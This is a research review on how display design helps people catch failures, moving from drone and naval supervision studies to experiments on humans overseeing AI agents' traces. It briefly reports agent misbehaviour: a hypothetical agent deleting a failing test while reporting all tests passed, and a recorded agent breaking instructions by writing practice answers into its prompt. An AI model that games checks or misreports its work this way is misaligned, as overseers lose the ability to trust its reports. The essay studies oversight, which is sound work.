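Morse and colleagues (2008), in *Application and Evaluation of Spatiotemporal Enhancement of Live Aerial Video*, tested how well people found objects of interest in live aerial video. People performed better with temporally local mosaics, which keep earlier ground in view, and the mosaics were easier to use than the alternatives. A steadier picture alone does not explain the gain, because one of those alternatives was stabilized video, which only removes camera shake.

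Keeping ground on the screen longer does not always improve detection. Suppose a drone flies at 15 meters per second and its camera covers 60 meters of ground along its path, so an object stays in view for 4 seconds. A searcher with a 10% chance of noticing the object in each second will find it 34% of the time. A mosaic three times as long shows the object for 12 seconds, which would raise the detection rate to 72% if the chance per second stayed the same. But the searcher also has three times as much picture to examine, and if that cuts the chance per second to a third, the detection rate would be only 33%.

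The mosaic still helps a searcher whose attention is uneven. Someone who looks away for 5 seconds can miss an object that is visible for 4 seconds, but has at least 7 seconds to find one that is visible for 12.

Mosaics also have drawbacks. The older parts of the picture are out of date, so a walking person may appear where they were several seconds ago. A noisy frame can cover a clear one, a problem that Morse and colleagues designed their system to avoid. Tall objects look distorted when the camera points forward, as *Mosaic Maps* (2006) reports from an Air Force test with a small drone. An aircraft that flies straight past a building may never film the ground right beside it. A mosaic shows that the camera passed over an area, but not how clearly it recorded what was there.

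### Synthetic terrain and symbols

Designers can also add information from maps and databases to the live video. In *Simulation assessment of synthetic vision system concepts for UAV operations*, Calhoun, Draper and colleagues (2006) had people steer and zoom a simulated drone's camera to find and designate targets. Symbols drawn over the video helped people designate points of interest faster. They also appeared to improve situation awareness and reduce workload.

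The Air Force Research Laboratory tested another version that surrounds the live video with computer-drawn terrain, which gives the operator a wider view. An early study found that this display shortened landmark searches, and *"Picture-in-Picture" Augmentation of UAV Workstation Video Display* confirmed that it improved them.

These experiments support using synthetic displays to locate things already recorded in a database, but they provide little evidence about whether the displays help operators notice something unexpected. A truck that arrived this morning is not in the terrain model, so the synthetic part of the picture would show an empty road. Symbols can also mislead if they lag behind the video or are poorly aligned with it, since a slightly misplaced label may point to the wrong building.

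### Lists of changes and instant replay

People often miss a change if an interruption hid it as it happened, an effect psychologists call change blindness. Movement normally draws the eye to a change, but someone who was looking away has to compare the current picture with a memory of the old one, and that memory usually holds few details.

St. John, Smallman and Manes (2005), in *Recovery from Interruptions to a Dynamic Monitoring Task*, compared several aids for people returning to monitoring after an interruption. The 35 participants each used one of five displays to watch a simulated airspace with about 50 aircraft and report significant changes, such as an aircraft descending suddenly or coming within 25 miles of their ship. Each 15-minute scenario contained about 36 of these changes. Five times per scenario, the screen went blank for 30 seconds or two minutes while the aircraft kept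 moving.

| Display | How it worked | Changes missed | Wrong reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map only | Showed the current situation | Many | Intermediate |
| Instant replay | Replayed everything since the start of the last interruption at 20 times normal speed | No significant improvement over the map | Intermediate |
| Replay with markers | Added red triangles to changed aircraft during the replay | Fewer than with the map only | Intermediate |
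| Markers on the map | Kept a red triangle on each changed aircraft until the person reported the change | Few | Most |
| Change list | Gave the time, the aircraft and what had changed, and circled the aircraft on the map when the person selected an entry | None | Fewest |

People with the list also responded 57% faster than people with only the map. *Getting Back Up to Speed* (St. John and Smallman, 2006) reports that the unaided group missed up to 48% of the changes during interruptions and 30% of those that happened while they were watching.

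People using replay still have to spot one significant change among 50 moving aircraft, now at 20 times the speed. Replay also takes time away from live monitoring. Once the researchers accounted for the difficulty of the changes, people with plain replay responded more slowly than people with no aid. They still used it 31 times in the first scenario, 34 in the second and 31 in the third, so frequent use is poor evidence that a display helps.

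The map markers showed which aircraft had changed but not how, so people often guessed. This explains why the markers led to few misses but the most wrong reports. With the list, both misses and wrong reports fell, so people were not simply reporting changes more readily.

With only seven people per display, small differences between the aids are uncertain. The bigger limitation is that the software found every significant change and listed nothing else, so the list nearly gave people the answers they had to report. The experiment shows that people can use an accurate list, but it didn't test whether they would notice a change the list left out. Research on complacency suggests they might notice fewer such changes than people with no list. St. John and colleagues acknowledge that automatic detection raises problems of reliability and trust, but they consider unaided detection poor enough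 to justify using it.

### The same kind of list alongside other work

A change list can fail when people have other tasks. Vallières, Hodgetts and colleagues (2016), in *Supporting dynamic change detection*, built one into another naval simulation. The 51 students in their first experiment had to classify aircraft by threat, decide which were most urgent and fire at hostile ones. Some aircraft turned hostile during the task, and a change counted as missed if the student took no action on the aircraft within 15 seconds.

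Students with the list missed 14.9% of these changes, compared with 13.2% for students without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The test result implies a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 percentage points fewer misses with the list to 5.1 points more, so any benefit was probably small.

Other measures were worse with the list. Students more often failed to respond to a change even after looking at the changed aircraft or its entry in the list. They also let more hostile aircraft hit the ship, and they rated the mental demand at 7.2 out of 10, compared with 6.3 without the list. They spent only 2.4% of their time looking at the list.

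In a second experiment, 39 other students only had to detect changes. Those with the list missed far fewer changes than those without it (a difference of about 1.6 standard deviations), responded faster and reported less mental demand. They looked at the list 11.5% of the time.

Vallières and colleagues conclude that the busier students did not have enough attention left to use the list. A difference between the tasks may also have mattered. In the first experiment, students had to work out from five properties whether an aircraft had become hostile, while in the second the software displayed the threat level, so students who noticed an entry in the list had much less left to work out.

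The contents of the list may also explain why it helped busy students less than St. John and colleagues' results suggest it should. The list showed all 33 changes in each four-minute scenario without marking the 8 that were critical. A new change occurred about every 7 seconds, compared with one every 25 seconds in the earlier study, whose list contained only significant changes. The 15-second limit was also strict, since a student who found a change in the list after 20 seconds got no credit, but the limit cannot explain the additional hits on the ship. Vallières and colleagues suggest sorting the list with the most important changes at the top.

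### Timelines for several drones

In *Assisting Interruption Recovery in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, Scott, Mercier and colleagues (2006) thought replay might work better if people could choose what to watch. They built a timeline with an icon for each event, such as a new threat or a drone changing its route. In one version, selecting an icon showed the map as it was at that moment. Another version could also replay a chosen period at ten times normal speed.

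Nine students each supervised four simulated drones for 35 minutes. Six times, they had to leave for about two minutes to do a task in another room. Students with a timeline later reported 90% of the events they had missed while away, compared with 75% for students without one. The researchers call this a trend, but the nine students were split among three groups (two with different timelines and one with none), so one unusually attentive person could account for much of the difference.

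The timelines did not significantly change how long students took to resume the task. Scott and colleagues report more accurate decisions after simple events, using a 10% significance threshold, but the p-value was 0.102, just above that. After complex events, the timelines had no detectable effect on accuracy. In one complex event, a threat had appeared on a drone's route and was moving south, so the better detour went north. A student could notice the threat on the timeline and still send the drone south.

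Students found the timeline cluttered. They relied on the threat and target icons to decide what to do, and used the drone status icons only to complete their reports. The researchers recommend limiting a timeline to events relevant to the mission's goals. They also wanted the display to connect past events more clearly to the current map.

A later experiment supports the basic design. In Sasangohar, Scott and Cummings (2014), *Supervisory-level interruption recovery in time-critical control tasks*, people acting as the commander of a simulated drone team recovered from interruptions faster and more accurately when they had a timeline.

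Whether to put such information on the main map or beside it depends on what the person is doing. St. John and Smallman describe a mission display that summarized incoming messages as a row of icons showing the sender, topic and time. People could find relevant information more easily in the icons than in chat messages or notes on the map. In the same kind of mission, however, putting new messages directly on the map and hiding the older ones worked better. St. John and Smallman suggest that clutter matters less just after an interruption, when the person's main task is catching up.

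### When highlighting hides other targets

Highlighting adds to the clutter people have to search through. In an earlier naval experiment that St. John and Smallman describe, people who saw circles around changed aircraft took 29% longer to find critical changes than people with a list. The circles showed where changes had happened but not which mattered most. Another display faded the less threatening aircraft so that the others stood out, which substantially improved performance.

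A mark can also draw attention away from whatever the software has not marked. Yeh, Wickens and Seagull (1999), in *Target Cuing in Visual Search*, had people look for targets hidden in terrain while a display pointed to the locations of some of them. The cues helped people detect the targets they expected but made them less likely to notice unexpected ones. This drop was smaller when the cues lined up with the scene than when they appeared in a fixed position on the display.

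An average improvement can hide a drop in detection of the anomalies that the software doesn't highlight. For example, an overseer might notice 60% of anomalies without highlighting, but 90% of highlighted anomalies and only 30% of the others with it. If the software highlights 80% of anomalies, the overall hit rate would rise to 78% (0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 30%). The overall rate would exceed the original 60% whenever the software highlights more than half of the anomalies.

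But the overseer now misses 70% of the anomalies that the software did not recognize, up from 40%, and a person is the only safeguard in those cases. An experiment that plants only highlighted anomalies would show a large benefit and no harm.

### Displays of limits and relationships

Ecological interface design, which Vicente and Rasmussen set out in 1992, can reveal failures that designers did not foresee. The display shows the physical laws and limits that govern the system instead of marking known problems, so that operators can see any departure from them. A drone display might show on a map how far the aircraft could glide without its engine. It might also plot engine power, speed and altitude together, so that a descent with no power forms a recognizable pattern.

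At Nogales, the pilot saw the altitude fall, but the main display did not show engine data. A display that combined altitude and engine data might have helped the pilot connect the two, without an alarm and without designers having to predict that a misplaced lever could close the fuel valve.

Some of the best evidence on detection comes from nuclear power. In *Evaluation of Ecological Interface Design for Nuclear Process Control*, Burns, Skraaning and colleagues (2008) tested three kinds of display with licensed operators in a realistic simulator. Ecological displays improved situation awareness in scenarios without a written procedure, mainly while operators were detecting the problem. The displays did not help in scenarios covered by a procedure. On one measure, operators using them did worse in the later stage of dealing with the problem.

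This pattern fits the aim of the design, but it shows better awareness in a power plant, not a higher hit rate among remote pilots. Work on ecological displays for drones has looked at whether one person could both fly the aircraft and operate its camera during a wilderness search. It remains uncertain whether such displays help remote pilots notice unforeseen failures.

### Transparency about plans and reasons

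When automation chooses the action, a display can also show how it reached the choice. Researchers call this transparency. Chen, Procci and colleagues (2014), in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, proposed a model for the US Army Research Laboratory with three levels, which follow Endsley's perception, comprehension and projection:

1. what the agent is trying to do, including its goals, current state and plan,
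2. why it chose that plan, including the facts and limits it took into account,
3. what it expects to happen, including how uncertain the prediction is.

Suppose software recommends sending a particular drone to inspect a boat. At level 1, the operator sees the drone and its route. Level 2 adds that the software chose this drone because it was closest. Level 3 adds that the drone should arrive in six minutes with enough fuel to return, but that the fuel estimate depends on an uncertain wind forecast. An operator who knows the wind has changed can see why the plan might fail.

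In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado and colleagues (2016) tested the model with people directing a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and a second as a backup. Its first choice was not always the better plan, so participants had to decide when to reject it. Each participant worked at three levels of transparency: plans alone, plans with reasons, and plans with reasons and predictions. As transparency increased, participants made better choices and trusted the agent more, with no increase in workload or response time.

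Tests of a related multi-vehicle interface had similar results. *Human-Autonomy Teaming And Agent Transparency* (Chen and Barnes, 2016) reported that greater transparency improved the combined performance of people and agents, and brought people's trust closer to the agent's actual abilities. In another evaluation, *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), performance improved when the interface showed uncertainty, but the interface appeared to become less usable. A designer who relied only on usability ratings might have removed this helpful information.

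People can perform better overall and still fail to catch the agent's mistakes. For example, if an agent's first plan is right in 70 of 100 missions, persuasive explanations that make people accept more right and wrong plans can increase the number of correct decisions, even though people catch fewer of the 30 wrong plans.

| | Without explanations | With persuasive explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good plans accepted | 80% | 95% |
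| Bad plans rejected (hit rate) | 40% | 15% |
| Correct decisions out of 100 | 68 | 71 |
| d′ | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| c | 0.55 | 1.34 |

Correct decisions increase, even though people reject far fewer bad plans and are hardly any better at telling good plans from bad. If the agent's first plan were right only half the time, the explanations would reduce correct decisions from 60 to 55. Because higher trust is an improvement only when the agent is reliable, researchers testing transparency have to report how often people rejected bad plans separately from how often they accepted good ones.

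Results across experiments are less uniform than these early tests suggest. A systematic review in Koen van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, found an overall trend toward better situation awareness and performance, but the effects varied with the task, the type of agent and how well designers had built the added information into the main display.

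The dissertation also includes *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, an experiment by van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues in which 34 ship navigators interpreted information from a system designed to avoid collisions and groundings. Transparency affected their situation awareness and task performance but not their mental workload. The task is a useful test of comprehension, but it is easier than noticing an unannounced fault during a long watch, because the navigators knew they had to study the display.

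*The benefits of automation transparency are dependent on human attention control capacity* (2025) suggests that people's ability to use the additional information may depend on how well they can control their attention. If so, an average improvement could come mostly from some operators while others gain little. Busy operators may also have too little attention to spare for explanations, just as the students in Vallières and colleagues' first experiment seem to have had too little for the change list.

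Militaries are beginning to use AI agents in a similar role. Richard and colleagues report that in June 2026 the US Department of War launched Agent Network, whose agents scan intelligence and operational systems and present options to commanders. But Mercado and colleagues wrote the simulation for their experiment, so they could make the displayed reasons match the agent's actual ones. A language model's stated reasons may omit what determined its choice. If they do, showing more of them could raise an overseer's trust without making mistakes easier to find.

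### What the effective displays have in common

The displays that improved detection generally left people with less to remember or infer. A mosaic keeps earlier ground in view, so searchers do not have to remember it. A change list saves people from comparing the current map with a remembered one. Replay and map markers each still required people to remember or infer something.

The comparison by St. John and colleagues is the strongest support for this explanation because it tested several aids on the same task, but it is only one small experiment. The explanation is also incomplete, since a similar list failed to help busy students. A display must save more effort than it takes to read, which usually means leaving out irrelevant events. However, the software may also leave out an important event that its designers did not expect to matter.

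Each of these displays suggests a counterpart for people overseeing AI agents. The drone and naval experiments did not test these versions.

| Display | Possible counterpart for an AI agent | Main risk | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Earlier screenshots and file excerpts that stay beside the current step | The earlier material may be out of date | Untested |
| Synthetic overlay | Labels on commands that affect production systems or customer data | A label may be wrong or missing | Untested |
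| Change list | A short list of consequential changes, such as deleted tests, new permissions and sent messages, with links to the trace | Software may not recognize a change as consequential | Untested |
| Timeline | Each agent's decisions and failures since the overseer last looked | Clutter | ParallelPilot's log is similar, but its experiment measured speed and not detection |
| Ecological display | The task's limits shown together with the agent's spending, access and changes to files | Many errors break no measurable limit | Untested |
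| Transparency | The agent's plan, reasons and expected effects beside each proposed action | Stated reasons may not match the behavior | Researchers have begun to test displays of agent traces |

The change list is probably the easiest of these to build, because software already records an agent's commands and file changes. The list also would not have to rely on the agent's own account. If an agent deleted a failing test and reported that all tests passed, the list would still show the deletion.

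Experimenters could test whether such a list improves detection by giving some overseers only the full trace and others the same trace plus the list. They would need to plant some anomalies that the list includes and some that it omits, and count false alarms as well as hits. They should also give the overseers other work, because the list in the naval simulation helped people only when they had no other work.

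## Displays for checking the work of AI agents

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports one experiment of this kind, though with a different list. It was the last of three studies carried out with the web agent Magentic-UI. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

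### Small errors in a long trace

Magentic-UI shows its trace beside a browser window. The trace contains the plan, each action with the agent's stated reason, and summaries of groups of actions. In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. The agent had to put a pizza in an online shopping cart, collect tuna recipes from a website, and work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

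Participants could edit the plan, take over the browser and try again. Even so, 1 of 9 completed attempts at the pizza task ended with a wrong result, as did 5 of 10 at the recipe task and 10 of 12 at the aquarium task.

The one failure with the pizza involved a participant who had added garlic puffs and fries to the order. The log listed three items as added to the cart. The participant read this and believed it, although the browser contained evidence that the cart held only two.

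In the aquarium task, the agent failed to find the youth price for six participants and used an estimate instead. Three of them noticed, but none of the three reached the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family did not live in Washington State, whose residents pay less, and only two participants noticed. Magentic-UI had prompted one of them, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

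Many participants looked mainly at the final answer, and some examined the trace only if something seemed wrong. An estimated price looks like any other price, so it gives users no reason to check the trace. Others noticed a warning sign and ignored it. One saw that the agent was not using the official website and said, "I'm just gonna trust it."

Most participants found the trace too long or repetitive. Showing text and live actions side by side may add to the problem. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), which used a similar split screen, eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and they often missed actions because the screen changed quickly.

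People sometimes notice a fault and accept it, so the failure counts don't measure how often people miss faults. One participant knew that the agent had found only five of six tuna recipes and thought this was "probably good enough".

### Steps, sources or requirements

For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues designed three shorter summaries of a trace:

- a flowchart of the agent's main actions,
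- a written justification of the answer, with underlined phrases that opened highlighted screenshots (the "citation" design),
- a checklist of what must be true for the answer to be right, followed by the assumptions the agent had made (the "specification" design).

Participants imagined that they had given the agent a task and come back after it finished. They had to decide whether its answer was correct, and could open the full trace at any time. Each person used all three designs, checking two wrong answers and one right answer with each.

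| Design | Wrong answers identified | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 6.5 min |
| Citation | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 6.5 min |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 8.7 min |

People did best with the specification on both correct and incorrect answers, so its advantage did not come just from people rejecting more answers. But each design was tested on different tasks, and some errors may have been easier to find than others. For example, one wrong answer in the specification set listed five gyms near a museum when only two qualified, while one in the flowchart set linked to the wrong dog genome files.

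The scoring also differed slightly between sets. Participants could answer that they had insufficient information, and the researchers accepted this as correct for both tasks with wrong answers in the citation set, but for only one such task in each of the other sets.

Even if the tasks had been equally hard and every judgment independent, the 95% confidence interval for the 26-point gap between flowchart and specification would run from about −2 to 54 points. People also spent over two minutes longer with the specification and went back to the original trace more often (eight times, compared with four for the flowchart and two for the citations), so some of the specification's advantage may have come from more checking.

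### Why a reasonable process persuades

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote, "I think I could follow a similar process as it did."

A reasonable-looking process is weak evidence that an agent's answer is right, because the process often looks reasonable for wrong answers too. Suppose half of an agent's answers are right, and the process looks reasonable for 95% of the right answers and 80% of the wrong ones. Seeing a reasonable-looking process then raises the chance that an answer is right from 50% to only 54%.

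A flowchart can reveal a step that the agent left out. One task required the agent to check whether the people recommending a hiking trail had children, and a participant caught an error by noticing that it never did. But if the agent opens the right page, the flowchart looks the same whether it reads the page correctly or misreads it.

Highlighted evidence is similarly limited because it shows where the agent looked but not any better source it never opened. One participant complained that citations make people follow the agent's path and make it hard to check the answer any other way.

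A list of assumptions can help because it shows where the agent could have chosen differently. An overseer who lives in Seattle can reject the assumption "not a Washington resident" without reading the trace. Reporting what the agent failed to find also helps, because it shows that a price in the answer is only an estimate. One participant preferred the specification for this reason and said the other two designs conveyed "confidence in the result when there really wasn't any".

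The evidence for these two features comes mostly from such comments. The researchers did not compare specifications with and without the features. A list of assumptions also has the same weakness as a change list, since it helps only with assumptions that someone or something has recognized.

### The combined design

In the third study, 12 new participants judged four answers with the ordinary trace and four with an improved version. Half of the answers in each set were wrong. The improved version added highlights, a list of assumptions, and a list of requirements, each marked as met (green tick), unknown (yellow question mark) or contradicted (red cross). Selecting an item opened the matching part of the trace. The researchers balanced the tasks and their order across the two displays, and asked participants to spend about five minutes on each answer.

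| Measure | Ordinary trace | Improved version | Effect size (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgments | 73% | 77% | 0.18 | −0.52 to 0.94 |
| Time per answer | 233 s | 221 s | −0.29 | −1.95 to 1.26 |
| Time when people correctly found an error | 271 s | 230 s | −0.65 | −1.54 to 0.12 |
| Confidence in wrongly accepted answers (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.01 to 1.88 |
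| Confidence in rightly accepted answers (1–7) | 5.0 | 4.7 | −0.23 | −0.84 to 0.35 |

The effect size, Hedges' g, is the difference between two averages, measured in standard deviations and corrected for small samples. The interval for correct judgments runs from a moderate harm to a large benefit, so 12 people were too few to tell whether the improved version affects accuracy.

The rise from 73% to 77% amounts to two more correct judgments out of 48, and participants caught no more errors. The published averages imply that they identified 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display. They wrongly rejected two right answers with the ordinary trace and none with the improved version. With the usual correction for rates of zero, d′ rises from about 1.4 to 2.2. This apparently large improvement in sensitivity depends entirely on those two false alarms.

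The gain in speed is also uncertain because its interval includes zero. The comparison is between 13 successful judgments and 13 others, which may have involved different people and tasks.

The rise in misplaced confidence is the only result in the table whose interval excludes zero, and it barely does. Chance could have produced it, since it is one of several comparisons between small groups of judgments. If the rise is real, it matters for how people decide what to check again. With the ordinary trace, people were 1.4 points less confident in the wrong answers they accepted than in the right ones, so low confidence was a useful warning. With the improved version, they were about equally confident in both.

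Participants could also use the web freely, and many did the task themselves to check the answer. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues think this may have reduced the difference between the displays. Several participants said they would not make that much effort in everyday use, where a summary might have more influence on their decision.

### Green ticks and hand-made annotations

The researchers wrote the requirements, assumptions and highlights by hand, based on what the agent had reported. They gave a requirement a green tick if the agent reported in the trace that it had met it, even if the report was false. A tick therefore recorded the agent's claim, not an independent check. But it looked like more than a claim, and one participant said the tick made the system seem "100% confident".

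Ticks can also mislead people who check only some of them. If one of six ticks is false, someone who checks two at random has a one in three chance of finding it. Otherwise, they find two true ticks and have more reason to trust the rest. One participant predicted that they would check only some of a long list. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the ticks contributed to the misplaced confidence, but they did not test a version without ticks.

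The researchers made the annotations by hand, which let them try the design before building it. A finished product would need software to write the requirements, recognize assumptions and find the relevant evidence. This software would make its own mistakes, so the results might be worse than in the study.

Ticks would be stronger evidence if software checked the outcome directly. In the pizza task, for example, it could count the items in the cart. *OrchVis* (Zhou, 2025) describes a system that turns a request into goals with conditions a computer can test, such as a confirmed flight for less than $400. The system shows progress toward each goal and hides the agents' steps until the user wants to see them. Zhou had not yet tested it with users.

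Displays can also show the evidence in its original place. *PageGuide* (2026) describes a browser extension that highlights the relevant text on the web page. People judged an AI agent's answers correctly 77% of the time with this evidence and 65% without it. They also scrolled and selected text less when looking for information.

### Editing plans and approving steps

People can also look for errors before and during an agent's work. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied 248 people using an agent for six simulated everyday tasks, such as exchanging currency and booking flights. Some could edit the agent's plan, some approved or corrected each action, some did both and some did neither. The agent used GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model at the time.

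Three of the six plans were flawed. The researchers asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome, and counted trust as "calibrated" if people trusted a correct plan or distrusted a flawed one. About half the responses were calibrated in every group, so editing the plan did not help people judge it.

The 127 participants who could not edit plans were especially poor at telling flawed plans from correct ones. They distrusted about 13% of each, which gives a d′ of about zero. Trusting a flawed plan was not always a mistake, because the agent could still succeed, as it did 78% of the time on the credit card task with no user involvement. But about 84% of these participants also trusted the flawed plan for exchanging currency, which never succeeded unedited.

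Editing plans raised the success rate on the currency task from 0% to between 10% and 13%, but it lowered the average quality of the three correct plans from 5.0 out of 5 to between 4.3 and 4.8. Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Like the extra tests in *Looks Fine to Me*, these edits show that people were active but not that they checked effectively.

Approving each action helped most when the agent had to choose an itinerary for a trip to Japan. The plan was correct, but the agent usually picked an itinerary that did not match the request. Step-by-step approval raised the share of correct trips from between 3% and 6% to between 22% and 23%, so more than three quarters still went wrong even when people had a chance to correct the choice. Approving actions did not consistently improve results on the other tasks, and involvement in both stages increased workload.

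### Prompts that require a judgment

A cognitive forcing function is a feature that makes people think before they can accept an AI's output. In one version, people must give their own answer before they see the AI's. In the third Magentic-UI study, the agent calculated that passes to an art museum would save a group $195, when the correct figure was $265. Someone who had already worked out $265 would have noticed the difference immediately.

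According to the research review in *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulation by chatbots, forcing functions reduce automation bias more reliably than explanations do when people make single decisions. However, in a study with 373 participants, three forcing functions did not reduce the bias that AI recommendations introduced into assessments of psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

An overseer who has to commit to an answer before seeing the agent's may end up doing the whole task, which removes the reason for using an agent. The same review cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking took less effort than doing the task alone. A less demanding prompt might ask the overseer to write down only the requirements before seeing the answer. An overseer who had written "use the resident price" would then know to check for it. None of these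 studies tested such a prompt.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026), in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, tested prompts that ask people to examine an AI's plan. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, each with a plan and a finished draft from GPT-4o. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error that carried over into the draft. One group had to choose a step and identify what the AI had assumed. Another had to pick the most important step and consider what would happen if it failed or changed. A third group did both, and a fourth did neither.

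People who answered the prompt about assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who answered the "what if" prompt accepted it most often. The difference between these two groups was statistically significant, but neither differed significantly from the group without prompts. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" prompt more helpful than the one about assumptions.

A second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, ranks the four groups in the opposite order on accuracy, with the assumptions group last. It also shows higher accuracy on the tasks with errors, whereas the unadjusted results show lower accuracy on them. These discrepancies may have arisen because the analysis reversed the coding of right and wrong judgments. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for prompts about assumptions.

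The experiment also did not test a judgment made in advance. Participants answered the prompt after they had seen the plan and draft and rated how ready these were for use, so they already had a first impression to defend or revise.

### Finding information in a trace

Other experiments found larger gains in accuracy, but they measured something different. In *AgentGUI*, Zhao, Sohn and colleagues (2026) tested a workbench for running several agents. It shows the agents as workers in a pixel-art office and separates a trace into views such as a timeline, a list of files and a record of commands. Eight people answered set questions about recorded runs, using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another.

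Accuracy rose from 80% with the dashboard to 93% with AgentGUI, and the average time per question fell from 145 to 90 seconds. Excluding one participant who scored 50% with the dashboard would raise the dashboard average to about 84%.

Participants answered questions about topics such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and they received guidance on where to look. This tests how well people can find information they know they need, but an overseer looking for an anomaly has no question pointing to it. In one recorded run, the agent broke its instructions by writing the answers to practice questions into its final prompt. It scored 100% on the practice questions and 42% on the real test. The accuracy figures do not measure how many participants would have noticed this unprompted.

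*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring error detection. Its tool, VibeTrace, draws a coding agent's work as a tree and marks failed steps in red. Twenty people answered ten multiple-choice questions about short traces, half with VibeTrace and half with the ordinary log. Accuracy was 76% with the log and 95% with VibeTrace, and the average time fell from 99.7 to 44.0 seconds.

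Some questions asked people to locate an error or explain its cause, both of which help in repairing an agent's work. But someone who is asked where an error occurred already knows that there is one. Red marks also depend on a visible failure, so a silent defect would not turn any step red. In one example from the paper, a user opened three red steps and found that the first was a temporary limit on a search tool, and later searches worked normally.

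*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reported the largest gain, but its test was the narrowest. Five people searched 25 traces for features such as a command repeated at least 20 times. They found 2 of 25 features with a text viewer and 21 of 25 with a graph. Everyone used the text viewer first, so practice may have helped. The graph also merges repeated commands, which makes it especially well suited to finding repetition.

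Some tools have no results on whether they help people catch errors. AGDebugger lets developers rewrite an earlier message between agents and restart the run from that point. Epperson, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems*, studied it with 14 participants. Six of them summarized the errors they found in two runs that they knew had failed. The study described how people debug and steer agents but did not measure whether AGDebugger helps them catch more errors. In the evaluation of *TraceView* (2026), a viewer for agents that repair programs, five researchers were asked whether the display was clear and useful. ParallelPilot's experiment did not measure error detection either.

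In the table, "detection" means judging whether an agent's plan or answer was wrong. Scores on questions about a trace appear separately.

| Design | Sample | Effect on detection | Time | Confidence and opinions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart, citation or specification (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | 39%, 52% and 65% of wrong answers identified, on different tasks | 6.5, 6.5 and 8.7 min | Specification preferred on average |
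| Trace with requirements and assumptions (Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues) | 12 | None visible: 13 of 24 wrong answers identified with either display | 271 to 230 s when people found an error | Confidence in wrongly accepted answers rose from 3.6 to 4.8 out of 7 |
| Editing plans and approving steps (He and colleagues) | 248 | No improvement in calibrated trust | About 10 min longer for people who did both | No significant change in trust |
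| Prompts about a plan (Ghosh and colleagues) | 214 | Assumptions prompt better than "what if" prompt, but not significantly better than none | – | "What if" prompt rated more helpful |
| AgentGUI (Zhao and colleagues) | 8 | Not measured; quiz scores rose from 80% to 93% | 145 to 90 s per question | Lower reported mental demand, effort and frustration |
| VibeTrace (Yan and colleagues) | 20 | Not measured separately; quiz scores rose from 76% to 95% | 99.7 to 44.0 s per question | – |
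| Graphectory Viewer (Jyu and colleagues) | 5 | Not measured; features found rose from 8% to 84% | Three people finished within 10 min, compared with none | Rated 8 to 9 out of 10 |
| AGDebugger (Epperson and colleagues) | 14 | Not measured | – | Participants valued being able to reset messages |

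## How far the drone findings apply to AI agents

Experiments on people overseeing AI agents are few and mostly small, so designers have good reason to borrow from the larger body of research on drones. The case for doing so can be set out in three steps:

1. Overseeing an agent shares the features that make drone supervision fail: an indirect view, automation that usually works, and rare failures.
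2. People miss failures under these conditions because of limits on human attention, which do not depend on whether the machine is an aircraft.
3. Remedies that worked for drones should therefore work for agents.

If both premises are true, people overseeing agents will miss anomalies for the same reasons drone crews do. Concluding that the same remedies will help requires two more assumptions, that each remedy worked by easing a limit on attention and that it would still do so with a trace instead of a video feed. Remedies do not always carry over even between similar tasks. A change list that eliminated misses in one naval simulation did not help busier people in another.

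### Are the conditions the same?

The indirect view is the closest match, because an agent's overseer also depends on a display. The agent writes part of what that display shows, sometimes inaccurately. A working group at the 2025 seminar described by Langer and colleagues found similar conditions when one person remotely oversees a fleet of self-driving cars. The cars make urgent decisions themselves and request help with others. The group expected the overseer to struggle with limited information, an uneven workload and maintaining situation awareness from a distance.

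How reliably an agent works depends on the task. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) describes agents' abilities as "jagged", meaning strong in some fields and weak in others. Agents do well at programming partly because tests expose errors quickly, while legal work needs a qualified person to check it. In the complacency experiments, people noticed more failures when the software's reliability varied. Uneven agents might keep their overseers alert in the same way, but only if the overseers notice when the agents do badly, which is hard when defects give no visible sign.

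Failures are rare only in some kinds of oversight. Tang and colleagues' figures imply that developers objected an average of about 0.8 times per session. Dangerous commands are probably much rarer, so findings about rare signals apply better to approval prompts than to code review.

### Is attention the limit?

Radar operators, airport screeners, radiologists and drone crews all overlook things they could have seen, which supports the second premise. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarizes Parasuraman and Manzey's review as showing that complacency is a matter of attention, because people attend less to whatever automation handles. That explanation does not depend on the type of machine. Another group at the seminar called the problems of overseeing AI while it runs "old human factors wine in a new bottle". The group also asked whether auditors, who work afterwards,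 face different problems and need different tools.

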